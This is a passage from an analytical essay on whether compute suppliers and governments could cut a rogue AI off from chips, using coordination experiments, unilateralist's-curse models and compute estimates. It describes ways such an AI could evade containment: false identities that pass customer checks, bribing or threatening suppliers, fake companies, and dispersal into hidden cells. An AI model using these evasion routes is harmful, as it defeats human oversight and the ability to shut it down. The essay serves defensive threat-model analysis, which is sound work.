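In nine of the ten groups of eight that could choose partners, the lowest effort reached 7 within ten rounds. Over the whole experiment, the lowest effort averaged 6.27 in these groups and 2.93 in groups that had to stay together. Groups of 24 that could choose partners also did well, but no group of that size cooperated fully without that choice. The formal theory that Riedl and colleagues used had predicted the lowest possible effort in both versions of the game.

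The records of who dropped whom explain the difference. Players dropped a partner 39 per cent of the time when that partner contributed less than they did and the least of all their contacts. They dropped a partner less than 1 per cent of the time when that partner contributed at least as much as they did. About 72 per cent of the dropped lowest contributors then raised their effort, and most of them kept asking for the connection. In slightly more than half of cases, players who dropped someone reduced their own earnings, at least in the short term. By the later rounds almost everyone was interacting with everyone else again.

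Voluntary groups can also grow by merging. In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let people leave groups and merge them in a version of the game where larger groups had an advantage. Large, fully cooperative groups came to dominate in most of the communities they studied. Small founding groups seemed to establish a norm of maximum effort and a shared trust that nobody would panic at an occasional dip in effort. That trust would help suppliers, who might otherwise abandon a coalition after the first report of a defector.

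### When nobody knows how much is enough

In the games so far, players knew exactly how much they would gain from each level of effort. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, studied groups that had to reach a threshold without always knowing where it was. Each member of a group of ten received 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and lost €15 if the group failed.

Under the weakest-link rule, each person had to contribute at least the threshold for the group to succeed. The threshold was 15 tokens in one version. In the others, it was a random number from 14 to 16 or from 10 to 20, which people learned only after contributing. Under the summation rule, the group's total had to reach ten times the threshold, so some members could make up for others who gave less. The table gives the average chance of success after members had told each other how much they intended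 to contribute.

| Threshold per person | Weakest-link | Summation |
|---|---|---|
| 15, known | 90% | 60% |
| 14 to 16, unknown | 46% | 74% |
| 10 to 20, unknown | 15% | 50% |

The cost of contributing does not explain the failures. Contributing 15 tokens cost a person €3.50 and returned 75 cents to them directly, so the net cost was €2.75 to avoid a loss of €15. Even contributing all 20 tokens cost only €5 net.

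When the threshold became uncertain, average contributions hardly changed, but the lowest contributions fell, and these decided the result under the weakest-link rule. With a known threshold, 99 per cent of people contributed at least 15 tokens. With the widest range of possible thresholds, 17 per cent contributed less than that and 5 per cent contributed nothing. In four of the ten groups, somebody contributed fewer than ten, which made failure certain. Without a known threshold to show everyone what number to choose, each person has to guess what the other nine consider sufficient.

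Carlsson and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between known and unknown thresholds under the summation rule. They based their design on earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which success under this rule fell from 80 per cent when the threshold was known to 7 per cent when it was unknown. Carlsson and colleagues link the different results to pledges, which their participants mostly kept and the earlier participants often broke. The summation rule may therefore not protect a group from uncertainty about the threshold.

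Suppliers trying to isolate a rogue AI would also be unsure how much they had to do. A hosting firm that wants to refuse the AI must decide how thoroughly to check its customers, and perhaps nobody knows how thorough a check must be to catch an AI that is hiding its identity. If each firm guesses, the AI can go to the one with the weakest checks. An agreed standard would give all the firms the same target, as the known threshold did, but it would have to be high enough to keep the AI out.

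Pledges helped a great deal in this experiment. Before the groups exchanged them, the success rate under the weakest-link rule was 30 per cent with a known threshold and 2 per cent with the widest range. Weber reports less encouraging results from earlier studies, as do Riedl and colleagues, with communication working reliably only in small groups. Carlsson's participants also all had the same costs and knew it, so they did not face the problem that private costs create for suppliers' pledges.

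### From students to suppliers

Group size and mistrust should affect suppliers as they affect laboratory groups, because anyone who loses by cooperating alone faces the same calculation. Other features of the experiments are harder to reproduce among suppliers.

In all the minimum-effort games, players had the same payoffs and all did best if everyone chose 7. Nobody was trying to make them fail, whereas a rogue AI could bribe or threaten the supplier most likely to give in, and keep the deal secret. The experimenters also always announced the true minimum, and Riedl and colleagues showed players everything each member of their group had done. Without such information, suppliers might not know that their coalition had failed, let alone which member to blame.

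The stakes were also small: participants in the groups of eight at Maastricht earned about €15 on average. A threat to everyone's survival would give a coalition's members more reason to isolate the AI, but a risk of bankruptcy would make it harder for them to refuse to supply it. Most of these games also lasted many rounds, so the students could learn from failure. An AI might use the time after a first failed attempt to find more suppliers, so a coalition would do better to practise before it was needed.

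The experiments may be too pessimistic in one respect. Nobody in them could order the players to choose 7, whereas a government can order the firms in its territory to refuse a customer and punish those that don't. A firm that expects the government to enforce the order has less need to trust its competitors. This would not help with suppliers in countries whose governments gave no such order.

Two of the remedies also depend on outsiders being harmless. In Weber's experiment, the ten people waiting to play could not reduce what the first two earned. If two hosting firms refused to serve an AI while ten others sold to it, their refusal would achieve nothing, and they would have no record of success to show new members.

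Exclusion has the same weakness. Under the rules Riedl and colleagues used, if nine players in a group of ten choose 7 and drop the one who chooses 1, they each keep eight ninths of the best possible payoff. But if nine suppliers expel a tenth that is serving the AI, the tenth can continue to serve it. Expulsion would help only if it made the tenth supplier stop, for example because it needed the other nine's business more than the AI's money.

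## How likely is it that every supplier refuses?

In the minimum-effort games, one cautious student could spoil the result for a large group. Karnofsky's objection rests on a similar prediction that, with enough suppliers, at least one will serve the AI. Whether he is right depends on how likely each supplier is to refuse and how correlated their decisions are. No one has measured either for a rogue AI, so any numbers can only illustrate how much the result depends on these two factors.

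### If every supplier decides alone

Suppose there are n suppliers, and each refuses with probability p regardless of what the others do. The chance that all of them refuse is pⁿ.

| Number of suppliers | Chance that all refuse if p = 0.99 | p needed for a 90% chance that all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.999 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.9998 |

If each of a hundred firms refuses 99 times out of 100, an average of one will defect, even though each firm is very reliable by ordinary standards. For a 90 per cent chance of no defectors, each firm can fail only about once in a thousand times, which lowers the average to about a tenth of a defector. To keep the same chance with ten times as many suppliers, each would have to be ten times less likely to fail.

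If some suppliers are more likely to refuse than others, the chance that they all refuse is the product of their separate probabilities of refusing. One supplier that is as likely to sell as to refuse therefore halves that chance, however reliable the others are. If suppliers really do decide independently and there are hundreds of them, Karnofsky's prediction is very hard to dispute.

### Why decisions go together

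Suppliers don't decide independently, because they follow the same news, buy security software from the same companies and obey the same laws. If an AI has just attacked a hospital, almost all of them will want to refuse it. If it has found a false identity that passes the standard customer checks, it may deceive many of them at once.

Suppose that p is 1 in half of all situations and 0.98 in the other half, so that it still averages 0.99. A hundred suppliers are certain to all refuse in the first half and have a 13 per cent chance of doing so in the second. Overall, they all refuse 57 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent when p is always 0.99. Any variation in p that leaves its average unchanged makes unanimous refusal more likely, because pⁿ rises more steeply as p approaches 1. An increase in p therefore raises the chance of unanimous refusal by more than an equal decrease lowers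 it.

For a smoother version, let p come from a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. The curve Beta(9.9, 0.1) has an average of 9.9/(9.9 + 0.1) = 0.99. It puts p above 0.999 in about two thirds of situations and below 0.9 in about one in 40. The chance that all n suppliers refuse is then a product of n fractions:

9.9/10 × 10.9/11 × 11.9/12 × …

The chance that every supplier refuses is a product of fractions, one for each supplier. The first fraction is the chance that the first supplier refuses, 0.99. The second is the chance that the next one refuses given that the first did, and it is slightly higher because the first refusal is evidence that suppliers in this situation tend to refuse. By the hundredth supplier, the fraction is 0.999. The product is about 0.78 for 100 suppliers and 0.67 for 500. If 500 suppliers each had a 0.99 chance of refusing,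 independently of the others, it would be only 0.007.

This concentrates defectors in fewer situations without reducing their average number, which is still one in every hundred suppliers. When a coalition of 100 independent suppliers fails, it has 1.6 defectors on average, compared with 4.6 in the beta example. That is worse for a coalition that could have tolerated one small defector.

The beta example also assumes that the situation arises by chance, but a rogue AI might be able to choose when to act. If it could wait until suppliers were distracted or the evidence against it was weak, the average value of p would offer little reassurance. If p were 0.9 at that moment, the chance that a hundred suppliers would all refuse would be about 1 in 38,000.

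One supplier's decision can also change what the next one does. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe enough to use, discusses a similar calculation. If each of n AI subsystems has an independent probability p of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The guide rejects this model, partly because developers who caught one system trying to steal its own weights would watch all similar systems more closely. In the same way, every supplier that recognised a rogue AI looking for a host could warn the others, so the fiftieth firm it approached should be harder to deceive than the first. But news of a successful sale would make the remaining suppliers more willing to sell, since they would have less reason to go on losing money by refusing.

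### Counting decisions instead of firms

Now suppose that the hundred suppliers operate under five governments, and that each government has a 0.99 chance of making all its suppliers refuse. If the governments succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five succeed is 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. The chance would be the same with 10,000 suppliers. It therefore depends on the number of independent decisions, which may be much smaller than the number of firms.

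Any supplier that no government can reach makes its own decision about whether to refuse. If there were five such suppliers, each independently refusing with probability 0.9, the chance that every supplier refuses would fall from 0.95 to 0.56.

In June 2026, one US government order led to customers around the world losing access to two AI models. The Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order arrived at 5.21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company disagreed with it but complied. According to Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. Late that night, Amazon's cloud business said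 Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

However, neither model was a rogue AI, and the government knew which company to write to. An AI hiding on rented machines would be a much harder target. Colgan and colleagues doubt that American officials could quickly and lawfully cut off such a system's electricity. They say a shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous AI on identified hardware, but they find the law and the institutions uncertain even then. They also criticize current proposals for addressing who should decide to stop a system while neglecting how to carry out that decision.

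Two US congressmen introduced a bill in July that would let the government shut down rogue models in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* (2026). British MPs proposed powers over data centres in May, and a member of the House of Lords did so again in September. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* calls governments' current legal grounds for ordering a technology shut down "muddled and fragmented".

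A probability of 0.99 for each government therefore looks too high. If it is 0.8, the chance that all five succeed is only 0.33, slightly lower than for a hundred independent firms at 0.99. Having fewer decision-makers helps the coalition only if they can enforce their decisions.

### When honest suppliers disagree

A supplier may serve a rogue AI without being bribed or threatened, because it has looked at the evidence and mistakenly concluded that the system is safe. It may care about the public as much as anyone else. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why such mistakes become more serious as the number of decision-makers grows.

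Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of 20 countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, but the twentieth judges the benefits to be larger and goes ahead, cooling the climate for everyone. The countries may all want what is best for the world, but the one with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

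In their model, an action has a true value V, and each person's estimate of it is V plus a random error. People act if their own estimate is above zero. If the action is harmful, V is negative, and each person has some probability e of wrongly thinking it beneficial. The chance that at least one of N people makes this mistake is

1 − (1 − e)ᴺ

If 20 suppliers each independently have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous AI to be safe, the chance that at least one serves it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. This uses the same pⁿ calculation as before, but here suppliers serve the AI by mistake rather than out of disloyalty.

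The chance of error depends on how obvious the danger is. Suppose that suppliers' errors in estimating the value of serving the AI follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each supplier has about a 16 per cent chance of thinking it worthwhile. At least one of four suppliers will then serve the AI about half the time, and at least one of 20 will do so 97 per cent of the time. The figure for 20 suppliers falls to 37 per cent if the true value is −2, and to 3 per cent if it is −3. The curse is therefore worst when the danger is real but easy to underestimate. Better evidence also reduces the risk, because it makes the errors smaller.

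Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also applies when an outcome needs everyone's cooperation. Their example is a Norse myth in which the goddess of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and he has to stay. Similarly, if a withholding coalition needs every supplier, the supplier least worried about the AI determines whether it is cut off.

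In this model, suppliers' errors are random and equally likely to go in either direction. But an AI that hid what it could do would bias all the suppliers towards thinking it safe, so even the average supplier might be wrong.

### Lifting the curse

The simplest remedy is for suppliers to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. The firm that thinks the AI is harmless may not have seen the others' evidence. But Bostrom and his co-authors accept that discussion takes time, that the people involved may not know who the others are, and that well-informed people often still disagree. Time would be especially short if the AI was copying itself while the suppliers talked.

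Their second remedy requires no communication. A supplier's decision to serve the AI makes a difference only if all the others refuse, so it should ask what it would believe if they did. With 20 suppliers, it would have the only favourable impression against 19 unfavourable ones, and should probably conclude that it had missed something. In one version of the model, a person acting alone should go ahead if the estimated value of acting is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two people and to 1 with four. The method usually requires people to know or estimate how many others could act. Bostrom and his co-authors doubt that it is practical, because people are limited in how much they can calculate in their heads and can seldom express the value of acting as a single number.

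*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post that applies a 1998 analysis of jury voting to the problem, points out that if every supplier decides to refuse whatever it privately thinks, the refusals reveal nothing about the suppliers' judgements. A supplier that believes the AI is safe then has reason to trust its own impression again, and the argument starts over. The post resolves this with an equilibrium in which people who favour acting do so only some of the time.

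Suppose 15 suppliers each form an impression of whether an AI is safe, and each is right 75 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the AI is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The post's formulas then imply that a supplier with a favourable impression should serve the AI with a probability of about 15 per cent. If they all did this, at least one would serve a dangerous AI 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if they all followed their impressions. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

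A hosting company is very unlikely to choose its customers by lottery, so the equilibrium is not much use as practical advice. It does show that people who understand their situation can avoid the curse. There is some evidence that firms can reason this way. The post cites a 2003 study in which companies bidding at federal auctions allowed for the winner's curse impressively well. But suppliers facing their first rogue AI would lack the practice those companies presumably had.

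The remaining remedy is to let the group decide and accept the result, which Bostrom and his co-authors summarise as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would help, because that person is no more likely than anyone else to be too optimistic. Voting is better still, because it follows the middle opinion instead of the most extreme one. In the example with 20 suppliers and a 5 per cent error rate, the chance that at least half of them are wrong is less than one in a million if their errors are independent.

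In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until they agreed on guidelines at a conference at Asilomar the following February. Suppliers might likewise agree in advance to suspend service to a suspected rogue AI until they decided together what to do.

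But a vote binds only those who accept it. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine a country that wants to take part in a vote but intends to ignore the result if it loses, and they suggest that the others might fairly exclude it. Excluding a supplier from a vote, like expelling it from a coalition, would not stop it from serving the AI. They also note that deferring to national laws can move the problem to the level of countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the one most likely to permit it. Five governments that disagreed about an AI would face the curse just as five firms would.

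Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that society already has ways of restraining the most optimistic person. A single city could perhaps afford to alter the climate, but he thinks it very unlikely to do so against the rest of the world's wishes. An overly optimistic drug researcher also does little harm, because many later tests exist to catch a drug's dangers. He thinks the curse matters most where such protections are missing, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. On his account, laws and routine customer checks could make the curse much less of a problem for suppliers, but they would have to be in place before the emergency.

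### Cutting off a harmless system

This section has so far assumed that refusing is the right thing to do. But suppliers and governments can also mistake a harmless system for a dangerous one, and then its users benefit if one supplier keeps serving it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that many people in history did great good by acting against the prevailing view, including Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. The post also argues that the pressure to conform is already strong enough without a new principle in its favour. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm overall, though they suspect that people remember its successes better than its failures.

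The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where it says people already understand the dangers. A confirmed rogue AI would probably fall under that exception too. The historical examples are more relevant before anyone has confirmed that the system is dangerous.

How often each mistake happens depends on who has to agree. Suppose each decision-maker has a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous AI for a safe one and the same chance of mistaking a safe AI for a dangerous one, and that their mistakes are independent.

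| Who can cut the AI off | Dangerous AI keeps running | Harmless AI loses service |
|---|---|---|
| One authority, acting alone | 5% | 5% |
| 20 suppliers, only if all agree | 64% | almost never |
| 20 suppliers, by binding majority vote | almost never | almost never |
| Any one of 20 suppliers | almost never | 64% |

Requiring every supplier to refuse makes it very hard to stop a dangerous system, but for the same reason it gives a harmless one almost complete protection. Letting a single authority decide removes much of that protection. The majority vote looks nearly perfect only because the suppliers' errors are independent. If all 20 suppliers relied on the same mistaken intelligence report, the vote would be no more accurate than that report.

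The June order shows how difficult it can be to tell afterwards whether a cut-off was a mistake. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the method had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, and called the order a misunderstanding. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. It also reported speculation that officials had singled Anthropic out, given an earlier dispute. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and users regained access the next day, but that does not settle who was right. Customers had lost the service for over two weeks because of a judgement they could not examine.

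One safeguard is a right of appeal. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that an amendment proposed by British MPs in May would require ministers to give data centre operators as much notice of a shutdown as possible, so that they could challenge it in the High Court. The government had not endorsed the plan. An appeal would protect the users of a harmless system, but notice would also give a real rogue AI time to move somewhere else. Cutting off service first and hearing the appeal within days would reduce that risk, though a wrong order would still cause a short interruption.

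Fear of mistaken or hostile cut-offs may make isolation harder. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that businesses in Britain and the rest of Europe increasingly worry that the US government could cut off their cloud services. It cites a survey by the software company Proton in which 74 per cent of respondents feared losing access to services. Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud provider Civo, responded to the House of Lords proposals by urging Britain to rely less on foreign technology companies. If many countries took that advice, each would be better protected against a bad decision abroad, but there would also be more suppliers under separate governments. A coalition trying to isolate a rogue AI would then need more independent decisions in its favour.

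## How many defectors does it take to make the coalition useless?

The number of defectors a coalition can survive depends on the size of the suppliers and on what the AI needs the computers for. Suppliers range from firms with one server to Google, and an AI needs far less computing power to stay running than to keep up with the leading AI companies. The last section treated the coalition as beaten once a single supplier defected, which is right if every supplier could meet all of the AI's needs, as Karnofsky assumes in his objection.

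### A market with ten suppliers

Let k be a supplier's capacity, meaning the most computing power it could give the AI, and let R be the AI's requirement. If the AI can combine what different suppliers provide, isolation fails when

total k of all defectors ≥ R

Suppose ten suppliers hold 30, 20, 15, 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 2 per cent of all capacity, and the AI needs R per cent to keep running. If R is 1, any one supplier is enough. If R is 25, the largest supplier is enough by itself, but the five smallest together are not, because they hold only 17 per cent. If R is 60, at least three suppliers have to defect, and even the eight smallest together are not enough, because they hold only 50 per cent.

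| Requirement | Fewest defectors that could meet it | Most defectors that could fall short | Chance that isolation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 65% |
| 25 | 1 | 5 | 15% |
| 60 | 3 | 8 | 0.3% |

In the last column, each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of defecting, independently of the others. Although the suppliers are equally unreliable in all three rows, the coalition usually fails in the first and nearly always succeeds in the third. When R is 25, most of the risk comes from the largest supplier, which can defeat the coalition by defecting alone. That coalition should worry much more about this firm than about the five smallest.

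The weakest-link rule is the special case in which R is no larger than the smallest supplier's capacity. The summation rule applies at the other extreme, where the AI could use every chip on the market. Each refusal then reduces its supply in proportion to the refusing supplier's size, so partial refusal has some value. If the suppliers with 8 and 6 per cent defect, an AI that needs 60 per cent still lacks 77 per cent of what it needs, whereas an AI that needs 1 per cent has fourteen times as much as it needs.

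A large requirement also makes free riding possible again, as in any coalition that can tolerate defectors. When R is 60, the eight smallest suppliers hold only 50 in total, which is less than the requirement, so they can rely on the two largest to refuse.

### Keeping one copy running

To run a model, chips have to hold all its weights, also called parameters, in fast memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) at 8 bits each, or half that at 4 bits. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes, so the 8-bit version would barely fit, leaving little memory for the text the model was working on.

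Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have reached this size. One is Kimi-K2-Instruct, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Running its 8-bit version on long texts takes at least 16 chips, or two servers, according to vLLM's guide *Kimi-K2-Instruct*. The 4-bit version of a later model, Kimi K2.6, needs only about 640 gigabytes and fits on one H200 server, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* shows that four of the company's newer B200 chips can also run it.

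Newer models can be much larger. According to NVIDIA, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists setups with 32 H200s or 16 of the newer GB300s, although the smallest workable number may be lower. One copy of a large open-weight model from 2026 therefore needs between one and four eight-chip servers.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates the number of such chips in H100-equivalents, which its *AI Chip Sales* defines by comparing the number of operations a chip can perform per second with an NVIDIA H100's. An H200 counts as about one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which roughly 12 to 16 million were in operation. At the higher figure, one server is a two-millionth of the world's operating supply,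 and the total has presumably grown since.

The weakest-link rule is therefore very nearly correct for survival. Even a strict treaty might leave an AI enough unmonitored hardware to keep running. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a proposed agreement under which states would register and monitor any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. MIRI wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, so it has no reason to set generous limits, yet an eight-chip H200 server is below both.

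### Running a million copies

A single copy can do only a limited amount of work, and Karnofsky's scenario involves a huge population of copies. The number of chips needed to run them depends on the size of the model and how fast each copy has to work.

The most useful calculation comes from a 2024 online debate about AI systems that copy themselves from one computer to another. *Here is a little Q&A* (Segerie, 2024) had argued that such systems could become impossible to eradicate. Two of the researchers who replied, Ryan Greenblatt and Hjalmar Wijk, discussed whether a rogue AI could run a model too big for any one server by spreading it over several.

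Wijk imagined a model of 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, divided among 20 servers with eight H100s apiece. Each server does its part of the calculation and sends the result, about 32 kilobytes per token (a word or part of a word), to the next. A connection that carries 1 gigabyte a second, which Greenblatt considered normal for a data centre, could handle about 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halved this to allow for inefficiency and found that the servers would then use 20 to 25 per cent of their processing power. He thought the connection speed was borderline but would probably be enough.

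If this is right, an AI could combine chips in different machines, as the capacity model assumes. His figures also give a rough estimate of how many chips a large population of copies would need. If each copy produces 50 tokens a second, about the speed NVIDIA tuned its K2.6 setups for, 160 chips producing 15,000 tokens a second could run 300 copies. A million copies would need about 530,000 chips, or around 3 per cent of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025.

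The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. A smaller model would need fewer chips, and copies working on very long texts would need more memory. But it still puts the requirement far above the eight chips that keep one copy of K2.6 running. At Segerie's example rent of $1 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $70,000 a year, and 530,000 cost more than $4.6 billion.

### Training a stronger system

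A rogue AI might also want chips to train a more capable successor. The French AI company Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, on 3,000 H200s, about 0.02 per cent of the world's operating supply. Training a good model from scratch therefore takes far less computing power than running a million copies of a very large one.

Catching up with the leading companies would take much more computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025, SpaceXAI was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic 1.2 million and OpenAI 1.7 million. These totals include serving customers, which accounted for roughly half of OpenAI's use in 2025. Epoch AI also found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rogue AI that already knew which methods worked could skip many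 of those experiments.

| Purpose | H100-equivalents | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Kimi K2.6 at 4 bits | 8 | 0.00005% |
| Training a model like Mistral Large 3 | 3,000 | 0.02% |
| A million copies of Wijk's imagined model | about 530,000 | 3% |
| Everything OpenAI was using | about 1.7 million | 11% |

The last requirement also grows quickly. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so a rogue AI would have had to quadruple its own each year to keep pace. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher in the 2024 debate, considered this a decisive weakness because the AI would have to improve itself as fast as the leading companies were improving their models, with far fewer chips, while people tried to find it and shut it down.

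A rogue AI would have cheaper ways to improve, however. Post-training, the further training of a finished model, can add abilities at a small fraction of the original cost. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restrictions on post-training as separate from restrictions on training. Segerie expected much of the improvement to come from the people who develop open-weight models and look for ways to make them smaller and easier to run. A rogue AI could download their work instead of doing the training itself.

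Barnett and his co-authors also point out that rules on training become less relevant once somebody has trained a dangerous system. The priority then is to restrict inference, or running finished models. A coalition that denied a rogue AI the chips to train a successor would still fail if the existing model were dangerous enough.

### Who could supply that much?

Computing power is highly concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owns about 25 per cent of it, and Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips.

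If the five American companies all refused to serve a rogue AI, the remaining 29 per cent would be about 4.6 million H100-equivalents. This exceeds every requirement in the table, so their refusal alone cannot guarantee that the AI is isolated for any of the four purposes. But the 4.6 million belong to many owners. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes a "significant minority" of the world's total to companies too small to list separately.

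Suppose the computing power outside the Chinese share belonged to 384 suppliers with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, and each supplier had a 1 per cent chance of defecting. There would be a 98 per cent chance that at least one defected, as Karnofsky predicts. On average, though, only about four would defect, providing about 40,000 H100-equivalents. This is enough for 5,000 copies of K2.6 on separate servers, or for 13 simultaneous training runs like Mistral's. It is less than a tenth of what a million copies of Wijk's model would need, and about 2 per cent of what OpenAI was using.

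Running a million copies would take 54 such defectors. If each supplier decided independently, the chance of that many defecting would be negligible, but it would be much higher if one false identity could deceive hundreds of firms at once. A single very large defector could also be enough, since Google alone has enough for any purpose in the table.

A supplier's total capacity also overstates what it could give the AI, because other customers are already using most of it. The hourly price of renting chips rose about 30 per cent in 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. In a market this tight, a firm could hand over thousands of chips only by turning away customers, who would want to know why. The k in the formula should therefore be the capacity a supplier could divert without attracting attention, which may be small for many firms.

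A rogue AI doesn't need a willing supplier if it can steal computing power. One participant in the 2024 debate suggested that an AI good at hacking might take over more than 90 per cent of the internet and so have more computing power than the AI companies. But most of those computers would be of little use to it, because they have far too little fast memory for a large model and their connections are slow.

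Chip smuggling gives some idea of how much a refusal to supply can limit scale even when some chips get through. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, but Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 100,000 of them into the country in 2024, enough to fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. Epoch AI still doubts that smuggling could provide the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to come close to the large American companies.

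### What partial refusal buys

Limiting an AI's scale reduces how much work it can do, even if it keeps running. Wijk accepted this, though he was sceptical that anyone could fully shut down rogue AI systems of roughly human ability. He thought the world could keep them away from most of the chip supply, and he was careful not to claim that they could get as much as 5 per cent of it. Five per cent would have been 800,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough for a million copies of his imagined model, so he left open anything from very few chips to hundreds of thousands.

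Refusal also raises the price of whatever remains on sale, and this can slow an AI's growth or stop it. Suppose that an AI rents chips a month in advance and spends all its income on chips for the following month. Each month, the number of chips changes by the factor

income per chip ÷ rent per chip

If an AI earns $1.50 for each dollar it spends on renting chips, the number of chips it rents can grow by half each month, from eight to 530,000 in 28 months. If the rent rises by 30 per cent, as the market price did in 2026, monthly growth falls to 15 per cent and the same expansion takes six and a half years. If the rent rises by half, growth stops. If it rises any further, the AI rents fewer and fewer chips until it cannot afford even one server, although suppliers are still willing to sell.

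The result depends a lot on how much the AI earns. An AI that made $10 for each dollar of rent would be little affected by a 50 per cent increase, and one that stole its chips would pay no rent. Prices also won't rise much if one of the defectors is large and has spare chips. In the ten-supplier market, an AI that needs 25 can get them all from the largest firm, and refusals by the other nine will raise its costs only if that firm responds by charging more.

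One of the main disagreements in the debate was whether people could stop the AI from paying for chips. Ngo thought it would be hard to prevent an AI from making money through crime but relatively easy to prevent it from spending the money on chips. Greenblatt was less sure, since this would mean controlling everyone who buys or rents an eight-chip server. Wijk added that an AI could recruit people to buy chips from shops or set up fake companies to order them, and that many sellers hardly check who their customers are. Another participant had rented three eight-chip servers the week before, in 2024, without any identity check. Suppliers may have become more careful since then, but many of them would have to do so to make a difference.

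MIRI's study of illegal training shows that a limit can make something harder without stopping it. The original draft of MIRI's agreement limited computing power but not memory, so somebody could have trained a large model on thousands of small groups of chips in different places, each too small to register. MIRI simulated this and found that adding a memory limit would nearly double the cost and require five times as many sites. The simulation extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. The evaders in it are people, but an AI using small suppliers would face the same difficulty.

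More sites also mean more chances of being caught. Suppose that each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposure in any month. The chance that all of them stay hidden for the month is about 90 per cent with 100 sites (0.999¹⁰⁰), and less than one in 20,000 with 10,000 sites. The same pⁿ calculation showed that universal refusal was very unlikely, and here it shows that an AI that needs thousands of sites to stay secret will probably have at least one exposed.

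Finding one site does not necessarily lead to the rest. Wijk imagined a rogue AI organised as dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, and compared them to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have survived very expensive efforts to eliminate them. Cells that only run copies of a model have little need to contact each other. Sites that are training a model together have to keep exchanging data, and MIRI expects inspectors to be able to trace the other sites through this traffic, although an evader could disguise it. MIRI also expects some of the technicians who set up and maintain the sites to report them. Partial refusal should therefore be better at stopping a rogue AI from training a large successor than at stopping many small groups of copies.

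Electricity use is another clue. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, an eight-chip server needs about 9 kilowatts, as much as seven average American homes, and would be easy to overlook in an office building. The million copies would need nearly 600 megawatts, which is hard to hide in one place. Dividing them among many places would again require keeping every location secret.

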